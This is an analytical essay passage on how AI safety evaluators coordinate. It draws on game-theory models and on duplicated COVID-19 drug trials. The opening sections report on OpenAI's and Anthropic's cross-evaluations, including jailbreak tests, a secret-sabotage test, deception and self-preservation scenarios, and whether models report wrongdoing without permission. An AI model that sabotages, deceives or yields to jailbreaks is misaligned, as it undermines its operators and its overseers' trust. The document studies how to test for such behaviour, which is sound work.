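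OpenAI says that Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed what it had already found, such as the relative strength of its reasoning models, and largely revealed weaknesses it was already working on. The tests added coverage of less familiar areas, including whether models report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. The exercise came rather late to prevent much harm, because all six models were already public, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared.

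The evidence that different methods matter is stronger. Anthropic ran a second automated auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which investigated each model 50 times. It chose for itself how to probe them and mostly used short exchanges. In the first auditor's tests, o3 had often done as well as the Claude models or better, but in the second's it showed no advantage. The same company was testing the same models, so changing the method (or the auditing model) was enough to remove one of the main findings.

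The two companies also got different results for o4-mini. Bowman and colleagues found that o4-mini, like GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated with misuse more than o3 did, while OpenAI found it generally robust to jailbreaks. Both results can be true because OpenAI mostly disguised harmful requests, while Anthropic often gave the model instructions that encouraged cooperation. A developer that ran only one of these tests could easily have drawn too broad a conclusion.

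Outside evaluators also know a model less well than its developer does, a disadvantage that the detection formula counts only as part of $d$. Anthropic built its main testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of all conversations. In a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to software that discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns. They also report no scores for deception and self-preservation, because the auditor often failed to set up the complicated scenarios properly. OpenAI's 13 purpose-built deception scenarios, each run 100 times, supplied some of the missing results.

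OpenAI's tests had the opposite problem. Many of its attacks came from probing OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI simply replayed them against Claude. Claude's good score on conflicts between operators and users is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, since an attack designed around o3's weaknesses may miss Claude's. Almost all the deception scenarios also came from work against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, though the two companies' models performed almost the same on them.

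A second look can remove false alarms as well as find missed flaws. OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations each, and an automated grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the failures, they concluded that most of the apparent gap came from grading errors. The grader tended to mark polite redirections as failures because they were not blunt refusals. This check took little effort because the researchers reread answers rather than running the test again.

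The companies describe the effort differently. OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run", though it wanted more standard software for them. Bowman and colleagues say that direct coordination takes substantial logistical work, and they expect it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They think publishing test materials is easier to scale up. That would save other evaluators the work of building tests, but if everybody used Anthropic's materials, they would also share Anthropic's blind spots.

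### What the second evaluator should know

A second evaluator who sees the first result can skip what the first team covered and concentrate on what it left out. But knowing that result may also lead the evaluator to the same conclusion, especially when the test calls for judgement. If the first report says that a model gives novices no meaningful help with a pathogen, a second team with borderline results may interpret them the same way, and its report then adds little information.

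In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron gave five experienced fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners themselves had declared a match years earlier. A colleague told them, falsely, that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly declared a match. Three examiners then said that the prints did not match, one said that there was too little information to decide, and one stood by the original judgement. The sample was tiny and the hint was strong, so the study is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that experts can reverse their own judgement when they think they know the answer.

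Evaluators can avoid this by testing blind and then comparing results. The first evaluator gives a dated copy of its findings to someone both teams trust. The second receives the model, the question and the danger threshold, but not the first team's findings. Before exchanging reports, the two teams agree on what would count as the same flaw and how large a difference in scores would count as disagreement. After the exchange, they spend any remaining time on the points where they differ.

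Blind testing duplicates some work. In the capture-recapture example, B worked blind and spent most of its effort on 18 flaws that A already knew about. If B had seen A's list, it could have looked for new ones instead, and the pair might have ended up with 38 known flaws rather than 36. But without the overlap, they couldn't have estimated how many flaws were left.

How much to hide from the second team should depend on the kind of result. A working jailbreak is easy to check, because the team can run it and see whether the model complies, so there is little risk in sharing it. The team could much more easily copy a finding of "no serious flaw", or a score that depends on human grading, without noticing. So it seems sensible to hide judgements and reassuring results until the second team has recorded its own, and to share confirmed flaws earlier if time is short. Dangerous flaws should still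 go to the developer at once, since it can start fixing them without telling the second evaluator.

Comparing results before publication is useful too. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before releasing their reports, to reduce the chance that either had badly misunderstood how to use the other's models. This was a reasonable precaution, given the trouble Anthropic had with tools. But an exchange also gives a developer a chance to argue for a gentler report, and readers of the final versions can't tell whether that happened. A dated copy of each report from before the exchange would let someone check.

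### What companies promise about outside replication

In their published safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they manage severe risks, developers promise very little outside replication of their tests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. For outside replication of tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic scored 50%, OpenAI and Amazon 25%, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10%. The other five scored zero. Even these scores overstate replication, because a company also gets credit for handing a test to outsiders without running it itself. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the right to decide whether to involve outsiders.

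All 12 companies scored zero on another criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Such a commitment matters at least as much as blind testing, because if two teams work independently and disagree, a developer that can edit the second report can remove the disagreement before the public sees it.

The scores describe written promises, which may be weaker or stronger than what the companies do. Some of the scores are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

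OpenAI uses outside testers. It describes their independent lab work as open-ended testing, in which they apply their own methods, and treats the results as a supplement to the evaluations its framework requires. This is a good way to find flaws that OpenAI's methods miss. It is less good for checking OpenAI's own results, because when two different tests disagree, the cause could be the difference in methods or a mistake.

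## Why do organisations with the same goal duplicate some work and leave other work undone?

Organisations with a common goal can waste effort even when none is selfish or careless, because each must choose its work before knowing what the others will do. They may all skip a test because each expects another to run it, or all run it because each expects the others to skip it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, gives a rough estimate of how often each outcome will occur.

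### Five evaluators and one test

Suppose a company releases a model that anyone can download, and five evaluators each consider testing whether it would help someone make a chemical weapon. One good test is enough. Each evaluator values the result at $B$, whoever produces it, and running the test costs $c$, less than $B$. They decide at the same time, without knowing one another's plans.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed this game and pointed out that each player's best choice depends on what the others do. An evaluator should run the test only if nobody else will. The game therefore has five equilibria with a single tester, one for each evaluator. In an equilibrium, no evaluator would gain by changing its own choice. Any of the five would be ideal, but the evaluators have no way to tell which one to play, and Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually can't reach them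 without coordination.

If the evaluators are alike and cannot talk, a natural equilibrium to consider is one in which each tests with the same probability $p$. The evaluators need not choose randomly. One may decide based on whether its chemist is free this month, but the others don't know that, so its decision looks random to them.

An evaluator that runs the test gets $B - c$ for certain. One that holds back gets $B$ unless all $n-1$ others hold back too, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{n-1}$. In equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same, since otherwise everybody would switch to the better one. So

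$$B - c = B\left[1 - (1-p)^{n-1}\right], \quad \text{which gives} \quad (1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{c}{B}.$$

With five evaluators, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, $p$ is about 0.33. There is a 13.4% chance that nobody runs the test, a 33.1% chance that exactly one evaluator does, and a 53.5% chance that two or more do. Across 20 such tests, the same evaluators would on average leave two or three undone and duplicate ten or eleven, so the gaps and the duplication can have the same explanation.

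Each evaluator gets 8 on average, the same as if it always ran the test itself. Being able to leave the work to others doesn't benefit it, because the others can do the same. Together the five get 40, whereas they would get 48 if exactly one of them tested.

Adding evaluators makes a gap more likely in this equilibrium because each newcomer gives the others more reason to leave the testing to someone else. With the same costs and benefits, the chance that nobody tests is 4% for two evaluators, 13.4% for five and 16.7% for ten. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that this chance still rises with group size even if only one of the evaluators who volunteer has to do the work. Whether real groups behave this way is disputed, so the effect of group size is probably the least reliable part of the theory.

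### Caring about everyone's benefit

Now suppose that the evaluators share the goal completely, so each counts the benefit to all five and everybody's costs. A missing test now costs 50 in each evaluator's reckoning instead of 10. The best common value of $p$ maximises

$$nB\left[1 - (1-p)^n\right] - npc,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{c}{nB}.$$

This is the earlier condition with $nB$ in place of $B$, and $p$ rises to about 0.55. The table compares these two cases with a third in which somebody assigns the test to one evaluator.

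| | Each counts its own benefit | Each counts everyone's benefit | One evaluator assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests | 13.4% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Exactly one tests | 33.1% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Two or more test | 53.5% | 87.2% | 0% |
| Average number of tests | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Total benefit minus costs | 40.0 | 43.6 | 48.0 |

When evaluators care more about the common goal, the gap nearly closes, but they duplicate work much more often. This is sensible for evaluators who can't talk to each other, because the model sets the loss from a spare test at 2 and the loss from a missing one at 50. Selfish evaluators duplicate less in this model, although an outsider who saw an average of nearly three evaluators running the same test might conclude that they were competing.

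Assigning the test to one evaluator raises the total more than getting the evaluators to share a goal. Going from selfish to fully shared goals adds 3.6, and then choosing one evaluator adds another 4.4. If the evaluators stayed selfish but the test was assigned, the total would rise from 40 to 48. The chosen evaluator would have no reason to refuse, since it would know that nobody else was going to run the test.

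Diekmann also considered whether self-interested players could reach the better value of $p$ through "superrationality", in which each assumes that the others will reason as it does. They would then choose 0.55, but each would be tempted to deviate. If four others each test with probability 0.55, there is only a 4% chance that none of them will, so a selfish evaluator would spend 2 to gain an expected 0.4. An evaluator that counts the benefit to all five expects to gain 2, which equals the cost, so it has no reason to deviate. A common goal therefore helps, but it doesn't determine who should do the work.

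All this assumes that a second test is worthless, which exaggerates the waste when tests are unreliable. It also assumes that evaluators can run more tests whenever they care more, and most of them probably can't. Suppose there are 20 tests and each of five evaluators has the staff to run four, just enough to cover every test once. If each picks its four at random, they will on average leave between six and seven tests undone and run about five more than once. Each repeat uses staff time that could have gone to a missing test, and more goodwill wouldn't give the evaluators more staff.

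Agreement about priorities could make both problems worse. If all five evaluators ranked the risks in the same order and started at the top, they would run the same four tests and leave 16 undone. Evaluators who disagreed about the order would test for more of the risks by accident. Sensible evaluators would expect others to start at the top, and some would choose tests further down the list, but without talking to each other they would have to guess how many others were doing the same.

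### Acting now or waiting

An organisation that is unsure what others will do can also wait and see. Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, studied this choice for two firms considering entering a market with room for only one. In each period, each firm either enters or waits, and the game ends once at least one has entered. The same reasoning applies to two research groups that could each build a new test, if the reward goes mainly to whoever builds it, through grants, publications or reputation. This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, where everybody benefits equally from the test.

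Let the finished work be worth 1 to society and cost $S$ to do. A group that acts alone receives $\lambda$, which is more than $S$, and if both act at once, each receives $\mu$, which is less than $S$. A group that is still waiting when the other acts receives nothing. Groups with the same cost are willing to randomise when acting and waiting are worth the same, which happens at

$$p = \frac{\lambda - S}{\lambda - \mu}.$$

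Ideally one group would act at once, for a net gain of $1 - S$. Two things reduce this gain. Nobody may act for a while, and each period's delay multiplies the value of the outcome by $\delta$, a number below 1. Or both groups may act together and pay $S$ twice. A set of notes on the paper, *Bolton Farrell (1990)* (2010), gives the two losses as

$$\text{delay loss} = \left(1 - \frac{p(2-p)}{1 - \delta(1-p)^2}\right)(1-S),$$

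$$\text{duplication loss} = \frac{p^2}{1 - \delta(1-p)^2}\,S.$$

Here $p(2-p)$ is the chance that at least one group acts in a given period, and $p^2$ is the chance that both do. The denominator accounts for all the later periods in which they might still be waiting.

Suppose $S = 0.4$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $p = 0.5$. The groups would choose this value of $p$ if a group gained 0.6 by acting alone and each gained 0.2 when both acted. The ideal gain is 0.6. Delay reduces it by about 0.019 and duplication by about 0.129, which leaves 0.452, so the lack of coordination wastes about a quarter of the possible gain. The chance that both groups do the work is one in three.

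If the groups were more hesitant, with $p = 0.2$, the duplication loss would fall to 0.038 but the delay loss would rise to 0.091. Both would do the work only one time in nine, but on average they would wait 1.8 periods before either started. A funder could make the groups more hesitant by offering less to a group that acts alone, but with these numbers no value of $p$ gets the total loss much below 0.117.

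### When a central plan does better

A planner who assigned the work to one group would avoid both losses, but may not know which group can do it more cheaply. In Bolton and Farrell's model, each group has either a low or a high cost, which only that group knows. When groups choose for themselves, low-cost groups act immediately and high-cost groups hold back, so the work tends to go to the lower-cost group. A planner who doesn't know the costs has to pick a group at random.

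In the table, each group is equally likely to have the low or the high cost. Acting brings a group 0.8 if it acts alone and 0.1 if both act. The figures show how far each arrangement falls short of immediately giving the work to the group with the lower cost. "Urgent" means the result is worthless after the first period, and "not urgent" means it loses no value with waiting.

| Possible costs | Free choice, urgent | Free choice, not urgent | Random assignment |
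|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 or 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 or 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

In the middle row, both groups have low costs a quarter of the time and both act, which wastes 0.2. Another quarter of the time both have high costs, so in an urgent case neither acts in time and society loses a net gain of 0.4. The average loss under free choice is therefore 0.15. Random assignment does worse than the ideal only when the costs differ and the planner picks the high-cost group. This happens a quarter of the time and adds 0.4 to the cost, for an average loss of 0.10. When there is no hurry, high-cost groups eventually act, and free choice works better than random assignment.

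So even an uninformed central plan does better than free choice when the groups' costs are similar, whether or not the problem is urgent (top row). When the costs differ widely, the plan does worse either way, because picking the wrong group is expensive (bottom row). Urgency changes the result only in the middle row. Bolton and Farrell conclude that, in general, free choice is desirable when there is little urgency or a great deal of private information, and undesirable in urgent problems where private information matters less. The top row shows that free choice can be worse even when there is time to wait.

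Testing a model just before its release seems like work that a planner could assign. Time can be short (SecureBio had four days with Astra), and everyone in the field already knows which evaluators specialise in biology, so a planner would lose little by assigning the work. Research into new ways of controlling AI systems is harder to assign because nobody outside a group can easily tell whether it has a good idea. Giving each research question to one team would avoid some duplicated work, but the planner could easily choose the wrong team.

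Some arrangements combine volunteering with assignment. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* studies committees choosing between rival technical standards, where each side can hold out in the hope that the other gives up. Choosing at random straight away may do better or worse than waiting for one side to give up, but letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks can improve on both, even if the outsider doesn't know which proposal is better. For safety testing, this suggests letting evaluators volunteer for a short period and then assigning the remaining work.

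Bolton and Farrell also found that the coordination problem disappears as the number of firms grows very large, as long as everybody knows how costs are distributed. Each firm can then predict how many others will act, even though it can't predict which ones. This finding helps little in AI safety, where only one or two organisations may be able to do a particular piece of work.

### Work that takes several contributors

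Some safety work, such as a large laboratory trial, is a threshold good. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed a game in which each player makes either a fixed contribution or none, and everyone receives the good if enough players contribute. It is always an equilibrium for exactly the required number to contribute, but as in the volunteer's dilemma, the players have to know which of them should do so.

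Suppose that a trial needs 150 participants, and five companies can each recruit 50 at a cost of 2. A conclusive result is worth 10 to each company. One company's 50 volunteers make a difference only if exactly two of the other four companies also contribute, so if all five contribute with the same probability,

$$6p^2(1-p)^2 \times 10 = 2.$$

There are two solutions. In the optimistic one, each company contributes with probability 0.76. The trial then falls short 9% of the time, gets exactly 150 people 25% of the time, and gets more than it needs 65% of the time. In the pessimistic one, each contributes with probability 0.24, and the trial falls short 91% of the time. The companies, costs and benefits are the same in both. Only how likely each company thinks the others are to contribute differs, and either expectation turns out to be correct. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, since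 50 volunteers are useless on their own.

Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered refunds. If contributors recover their costs whenever the trial falls short, the pessimistic solution disappears in this example, and the optimistic one rises slightly, to 0.77. There is still an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, but contributors no longer lose anything if too few others join. Sponsors could get much the same effect by spending no money until enough of them had signed up.

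Nobody knows the threshold exactly. McBride (2003) predicts that a small increase in uncertainty about it will raise contributions when the good is very valuable to each contributor and lower them when it isn't. Such uncertainty is realistic for studies of whether AI helps novices, since Hong and colleagues' biology trial turned out to need far more people than its designers had calculated.

### COVID-19 treatment trials

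The COVID-19 pandemic is a large real example, and is much better documented than AI safety. Researchers worldwide wanted to find effective treatments, and *How COVID-19 has fundamentally changed clinical research in global health* observes that this common goal should have unified their efforts but did not. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues, 2020) counted 683 trials of treatments or preventive measures registered or published in the first 100 days. Half of them planned to enrol 118 people or fewer.

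Many of these trials tested the same drug. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria medicine that attracted a lot of media attention, was the subject of 104 trials with fewer than 5,000 planned participants each. Their combined planned enrolment was 75,217 people, almost as many as in the four largest trials of the drug. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* reports that by June 2020, 132 of 562 randomised trials in the main American register were testing hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine.

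None of the 683 early trials tested social distancing or lockdown rules, although billions of people were living under them. Poor coordination, like that of the five evaluators who all start at the top of the same list, is only part of the explanation. A single hospital can start a drug trial, but a trial that randomly varied when schools reopened would need a government and many schools to agree. Janiaud and colleagues also accept that urgency and ethical concerns made such trials difficult at first.

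How much of the work was duplicated depends on the definition. Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, examined 500 trials from the first half of 2020. They called a trial potentially redundant only if an earlier one matched it in phase, patients, treatment, comparison group and main outcome, and 4.1% met this test. Another 13.6% differed from an earlier trial only in the main outcome, often trivially, as when one trial measures the death rate and another the time to death. When Hutchinson and colleagues ignored both the outcome and the comparison group, 81.9% of trials resembled an earlier one. If duplication means getting substantially the same information, 4.1% is surely too low, and 81.9% is probably too high because a different comparison can answer a different question.

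The trials' small size was arguably a worse problem than repetition. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* calculates that if a fifth of patients would otherwise die, a trial needs 906 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 25% reduction in deaths. The median number that randomised trials planned to treat was 134. Among 112 trials whose investigators told Janiaud and colleagues about recruitment, the median trial had recruited 14.8% of its target by July 2020, partly because cases had fallen in some places. Trials of similar treatments were also competing for the same patients, so each new one made it harder for the rest to reach a useful size.

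Small trials can still be useful if somebody combines their results, but this is harder when the trials measure different outcomes. Of the 194 trials that Hutchinson and colleagues could judge on redundancy, design and recruitment together, only 29.9% passed on all three. The early rush does not fully explain why trials were small. *Challenges and lessons learned from Covid-19 trials* (Janiaud, Hemkens and Ioannidis, 2021) found 2,814 registered randomised trials by February 2021, and only 18% of them planned to enrol more than 500 people.

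The British RECOVERY trial shows what a shared effort could do. It tested several treatments under one protocol in more than 176 hospitals and enrolled over 12,000 patients in just over four months. By then it had found that hydroxychloroquine and the antiviral combination lopinavir–ritonavir did not help hospital patients, and that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. The 104 smaller hydroxychloroquine trials had planned to enrol about six times as many people to study one drug, although 21 of them were about prevention, which RECOVERY did not study.

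Other countries benefited from RECOVERY without running it. The Manhattan Institute's *Expanding the Use of Real-World Evidence Can Make FDA Regulatory Decisions Faster* says that the United States had no comparable trial, and that its drug regulator relied on RECOVERY's evidence when it authorised another treatment, tocilizumab. This was free-riding, but it did little harm because one good trial was enough for everybody.

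A large shared trial can also fail to enrol enough patients. DisCoVeRy, another trial of several treatments, planned to enrol 3,200 patients across many countries. By mid-June 2020 it had enrolled 758 in France and one in the rest of Europe. By contrast, the British health authorities strongly backed RECOVERY and asked doctors to give it priority. A common protocol seems to be of little use unless somebody also persuades hospitals to join.

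The hydroxychloroquine trials also show a weakness in the theory. In the models, organisations can't see what the others are doing, but trial registers are public, and researchers registered 86 of the 104 smaller trials after the first large one. Some had no doubt begun planning earlier, and others may not have looked. Janiaud and colleagues suggest that many wanted to help and to get answers for their own patients quickly, and had no easy way of joining a bigger trial. Credit may also have mattered, since a doctor who runs a small trial is its lead author but would be one of thousands of contributors to RECOVERY.

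Weesie (1994) argues in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that when organisations can see each other, each must decide how long to wait in the hope that another will volunteer. In the spring of 2020, however, dozens of research teams started their own trials even though another team had already taken on the work.

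## In theory, do visible or staggered commitments change what each organisation contributes?

An organisation that sees another's commitment may do less because part of the work is already covered, or more because the commitment suggests that the work matters or that its own share will no longer be wasted. Economists have modelled both reactions, and their predictions depend on how separate efforts combine and what the organisations know about each other. Most of the models assume self-interested organisations that value a public good and don't care who provides it, which only partly describes AI companies.

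### When efforts add up

When several organisations search for ways round the same safeguard, their efforts mostly count towards one total. If the others put in three extra hours, an organisation can put in three fewer and still reach the total it wants. Contributing less because others contribute more is called crowding out.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that crowding out can be complete. In their model, a small redistribution of wealth among the donors to a public good leaves total spending on it unchanged. In an invented example, two organisations each have a budget of 60, and each gives to safety work until the amount it keeps equals the total both give. Each gives 20 and keeps 40. If a funder then moves 10 from the first budget to the second, the first organisation gives 10 and the second 30, so the total is still 40.

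*Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) explains that this holds only if everybody who was giving still gives after the transfer. If the funder moves 30 instead of 10, the first organisation stops giving, the second gives 45, and the total rises. Money from outside the group also raises the total. If a government adds 12 units of safety work to the original example, each organisation cuts its contribution from 20 to 16, and the total rises from 40 to 44. Two-thirds of the government's spending only replaces what the organisations were already giving.

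Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, asked what happens if one organisation contributes first and the other sees how much. He found that the total is the same as when they contribute simultaneously, or smaller. The final version of his paper appeared in 1994, and Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, later chose numbers for an experiment on it. In their game, each player has 17 units to divide between itself and a shared account. Here the units can stand for staff time and the shared account for safety work. An organisation that gives $g$ units, when the total given is $G$, earns

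$$50(17-g) + t(68G - G^2).$$

Each unit an organisation keeps is worth 50 to it, and $t$ measures how much it values safety. One more unit of safety work is worth about $t(68-2G)$ to it, so if it were alone it would stop at $G = 34 - 25/t$. That is 15 units when $t = 1.32$ and 6 when $t = 0.89$. The table gives the results, with earnings rounded as in the experiment.

| Who commits first | Keener one gives | Less keen one gives | Total | Keener one earns | Less keen one earns |
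|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 | 0 | 15 | 1,150 | 1,555 |
| The less keen | 15 | 0 | 15 | 1,150 | 1,555 |
| The keener | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1,340 | 890 |

If the keener organisation commits to contributing nothing, the other must either contribute 6 units itself or accept that none will be provided. The keener one is better off, but the total falls from 15 units to 6, when about 23 would be best for the two together. This works only if the commitment is firm. Otherwise, the keener organisation would want to add 9 units after the other gave 6, and the less keen one, expecting this, would give nothing.

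The order in which two organisations commit makes no difference if they value safety very differently. In this example, the organisation that values safety more gains by committing to nothing only if the other would contribute at least four units alone. Gächter and colleagues also tried $t = 0.78$, at which the other would contribute only two units alone. In theory, the organisation that values safety more then contributes 15 units whoever goes first.

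Anybody who can set the order should therefore ask the least keen organisation to commit first. That organisation also has the most to gain from going first. In the table, going first is worth 665 to the less keen organisation, which can then free-ride on the other's 15 units, but only 190 to the keener one, which can free-ride on just 6. Varian proved that the less keen organisation always gains more from going first when the order matters.

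Organisations that choose their own timing may avoid the harmful order anyway. *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka, 2018) uses a related model in which two contributors with similar incomes both try to go first, and so contribute at the same time. Players in a laboratory study by Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) also avoided the harmful order.

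I don't expect Varian's fall from 15 to 6 to be common among AI companies, because it requires a commitment not to work on safety later.

A typical safety pledge promises a minimum instead. If the keener organisation promises at least 5 units, it will still give 15, so the less keen one will still give nothing. If the less keen one promises at least 3, the keener one will give 12. Minimum pledges below 15 can change who does the work but not the total. A company could come closer to Varian's case by closing a testing team that it couldn't quickly rebuild.

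The assumption that nobody cares who contributes is also doubtful. A company may want credit from customers or regulators for its own work, and that credit doesn't shrink when a rival does more. In an earlier version of their paper, Gächter and colleagues cite a model by Romano and Yildirim in which contributors get a "warm glow" from their own giving, which can reverse Varian's result. Crowding out should also affect only work that others can use, such as public question sets and published methods.

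Safeguards against misuse are closer to the weakest-link case, where a visible commitment can help. Suppose the two organisations in the table keep the same payoffs, except that $G$ is now the lower of their two contributions. Any pair of equal contributions from 0 to 6 is an equilibrium, because neither organisation gains by doing more than the other. If either commits to 6 first, the other will match it. If the keener organisation committed to 10, the other would still stop at 6, so $G$ would be 6.

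### When a project needs a fixed number of contributors

For a threshold good, later organisations need to know how much is still missing. In the previous section's laboratory trial, three of five companies had to pay 2 each for a result worth 10 to all five. When they couldn't see each other's choices, even the optimistic solution usually produced too few or too many contributors.

If the companies instead decide in turn, and each decision is visible and final, the fifth company contributes only if exactly two others already have. The fourth can therefore rely on the fifth if only one more contribution is needed, but must contribute itself if two are needed. By the same reasoning, the first two companies decline and the last three contribute. The trial gets exactly the three contributions it needs, and the five companies gain 44 in total, compared with about 38 in the optimistic solution.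 The pessimistic solutions also disappear, because the third company knows that the fourth and fifth will follow.

The companies don't need to trust each other completely. If the third company thought that each of the last two had only a 50% chance of following through, contributing would still bring it an expected benefit of 2.5 for a cost of 2.

A single test works the same way. If the five evaluators in the volunteer's dilemma decide in turn, the first four pass and the fifth runs the test. Together they gain 48, as much as if somebody had assigned the test to one of them. But the last evaluator may not be the best suited to run it, and there may be no time to wait for its decision.

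A promise to run a test is less useful than a finished test. Suppose the costs and benefits are the same as before, and one evaluator has promised to run the test and keeps such promises with probability $q$. A second evaluator that runs it anyway gains an expected $10(1-q)$ for a cost of 2, so it should rely on the promise only if $q$ is above 80%. The more valuable the test is, the more reliable the promise has to be. Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI developer has kept a promise until it publishes a system card, and by then it may be too late to run the test before release.

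### When organisations are unsure about each other

In the models so far, every organisation knows what the work is worth. Itaya and colleagues summarise a model by Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund in which only one of two contributors knows this. If the informed contributor goes first, the other can see what it does, infer the value of the work and do the same.

In an invented example, two companies can each do one unit of work on a suspected danger, at a cost of 4. Each unit is worth 0, 3 or 6 to each company, with equal probability. Company A has done a preliminary study and knows which value is correct. Company B knows only that the average is 3. If they decide at the same time, B does nothing and A works only when the value is 6.

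If A goes first and B sees it working, B can rule out a value of 0. The average of the remaining values is 4.5, which is enough for B to join in. A now has a reason to work even when the value is 3, because its unit of work leads B to contribute one too, and the two units together are worth 6 to A. Both companies then do work that neither would have done alone.

This depends on B trusting A's motives. If A is a competitor that gains more than 4 when B wastes its staff's time, A will work even on a worthless problem, so B learns nothing from seeing A work. An announcement that requires no work is even easier to fake. Early work by an evaluator or government institute may therefore be a better signal than early work by a rival, though the rival may know more about the danger.

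Organisations may also be unsure how much the others value the work. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) shows that when each contributor's valuation is private, contributing in turn can produce a higher expected total than contributing simultaneously. Early contributors are less willing to leave the work to others who may not do it.

Suppose each of two organisations has a 50% chance of caring about some risk, and only it knows whether it does. To an organisation that cares, one more unit of work is worth $10 - G$, where $G$ is the total work done by both, and costs 1, so it would do 9 units alone. If the two decide simultaneously, one that cares expects the other to do half as much as itself on average, and does 6 units. If they decide in turn, the second organisation, if it cares, brings the total up to 9. The first organisation's work therefore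 affects the total only when the second doesn't care, so if the first cares, it continues until $0.5(10-G) = 1$ and does 8 units.

| | Both care | Only the first cares | Only the second cares | Neither cares | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| In turn | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 6.5 |

If the first organisation had known that the second cared, it would have given nothing. But if caring organisations did only 2 units alone instead of 9, contributing in turn would lower the average total even with this uncertainty. Whether AI companies fit the example depends on how well they can predict each other's safety spending, which probably varies a lot by topic.

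Players can also keep contributing when they don't know their place in the order. *Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* (Anwar, Bruno and colleagues, 2024) extends a model by Gallice and Monzón in which players decide in turn whether to contribute, but see only the last few decisions. Each contribution costs 1 and produces a benefit of $r$, shared equally among all players. Each player contributes unless they see that someone before them did not.

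If ten organisations decide in turn, and each sees the previous two decisions but doesn't know its own place, one that sees two contributions could be anywhere from third to tenth. On average, 5.5 organisations have gone before it. If it contributes, so will everybody after it, and it gets $r - 1$. If it doesn't, the rest will stop too, and it gets $0.55r$. Contributing is therefore better if $r$ is more than about 2.22. If the organisations knew their places, the tenth would have no reason to contribute, so neither would the ninth, and so on back to the first.

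Anwar and colleagues mainly extend the model by letting players act in groups. If the ten organisations decide in five pairs and each pair sees what the previous two pairs did, the required $r$ rises to 3.33, because each organisation can also free-ride on its partner. The arrangement is fragile, since one failure to contribute can end all later contributions. It also seems a poor description of AI companies' public pledges, because these are dated and come from a few well-known companies.

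### When the benefit is information

Organisations can also wait for each other's test results. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models players who divide their time between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that may be worthless. For safety work, the safe option could be an established way of detecting deception in AI models, and the risky one a new method. All players see each other's results. One success proves that the new method works, and the longer they try it without success, the less likely it seems to work.

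Let $s$ be the payoff from the old method, $v$ the average payoff from the new one if it works, and $\mu$ the discount rate divided by the rate at which a working method produces successes. If $N$ players act jointly, they should give up when the probability that the method works falls to

$$p^*_N = \frac{\mu s}{(\mu+N)(v-s)+\mu s}.$$

With $s = 1$, $v = 2$ and $\mu = 1$, one company on its own stops testing at 33%, while five acting jointly continue until 14%, because a success would help all five. But Keller and colleagues find that if the five share their results and decide separately, they stop at 33% in the symmetric equilibrium, just as a single company would. They also slow down before then, because each would like the others to do the testing.

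The table starts from a 50% chance that the method works. One unit of effort is the amount that would produce one success on average if the method works. In the last row, companies keep their results secret.

| Five companies | Total effort before giving up, if nothing succeeds | Chance of a success, if the method works |
|---|---|---|
| Share results, each decides for itself | 0.69 | 50% |
| Share results and act jointly | 1.79 | 83% |
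| Keep results secret | 3.47 | 97% that at least one succeeds, 50% for each |

Secrecy ends the free-riding but creates duplication. Each company does 0.69 units of its own work, so if the method is worthless, they do five times as much work to find that out as they would if they shared results and decided separately. If the method works, the companies that discover this don't tell the others. Since AI companies withhold much of their safety research, the last row may be closer to their situation than the model's assumption that everybody sees everything. Persuading them to publish would reduce the duplication, but could leave some methods undertested unless they agreed on who would continue.

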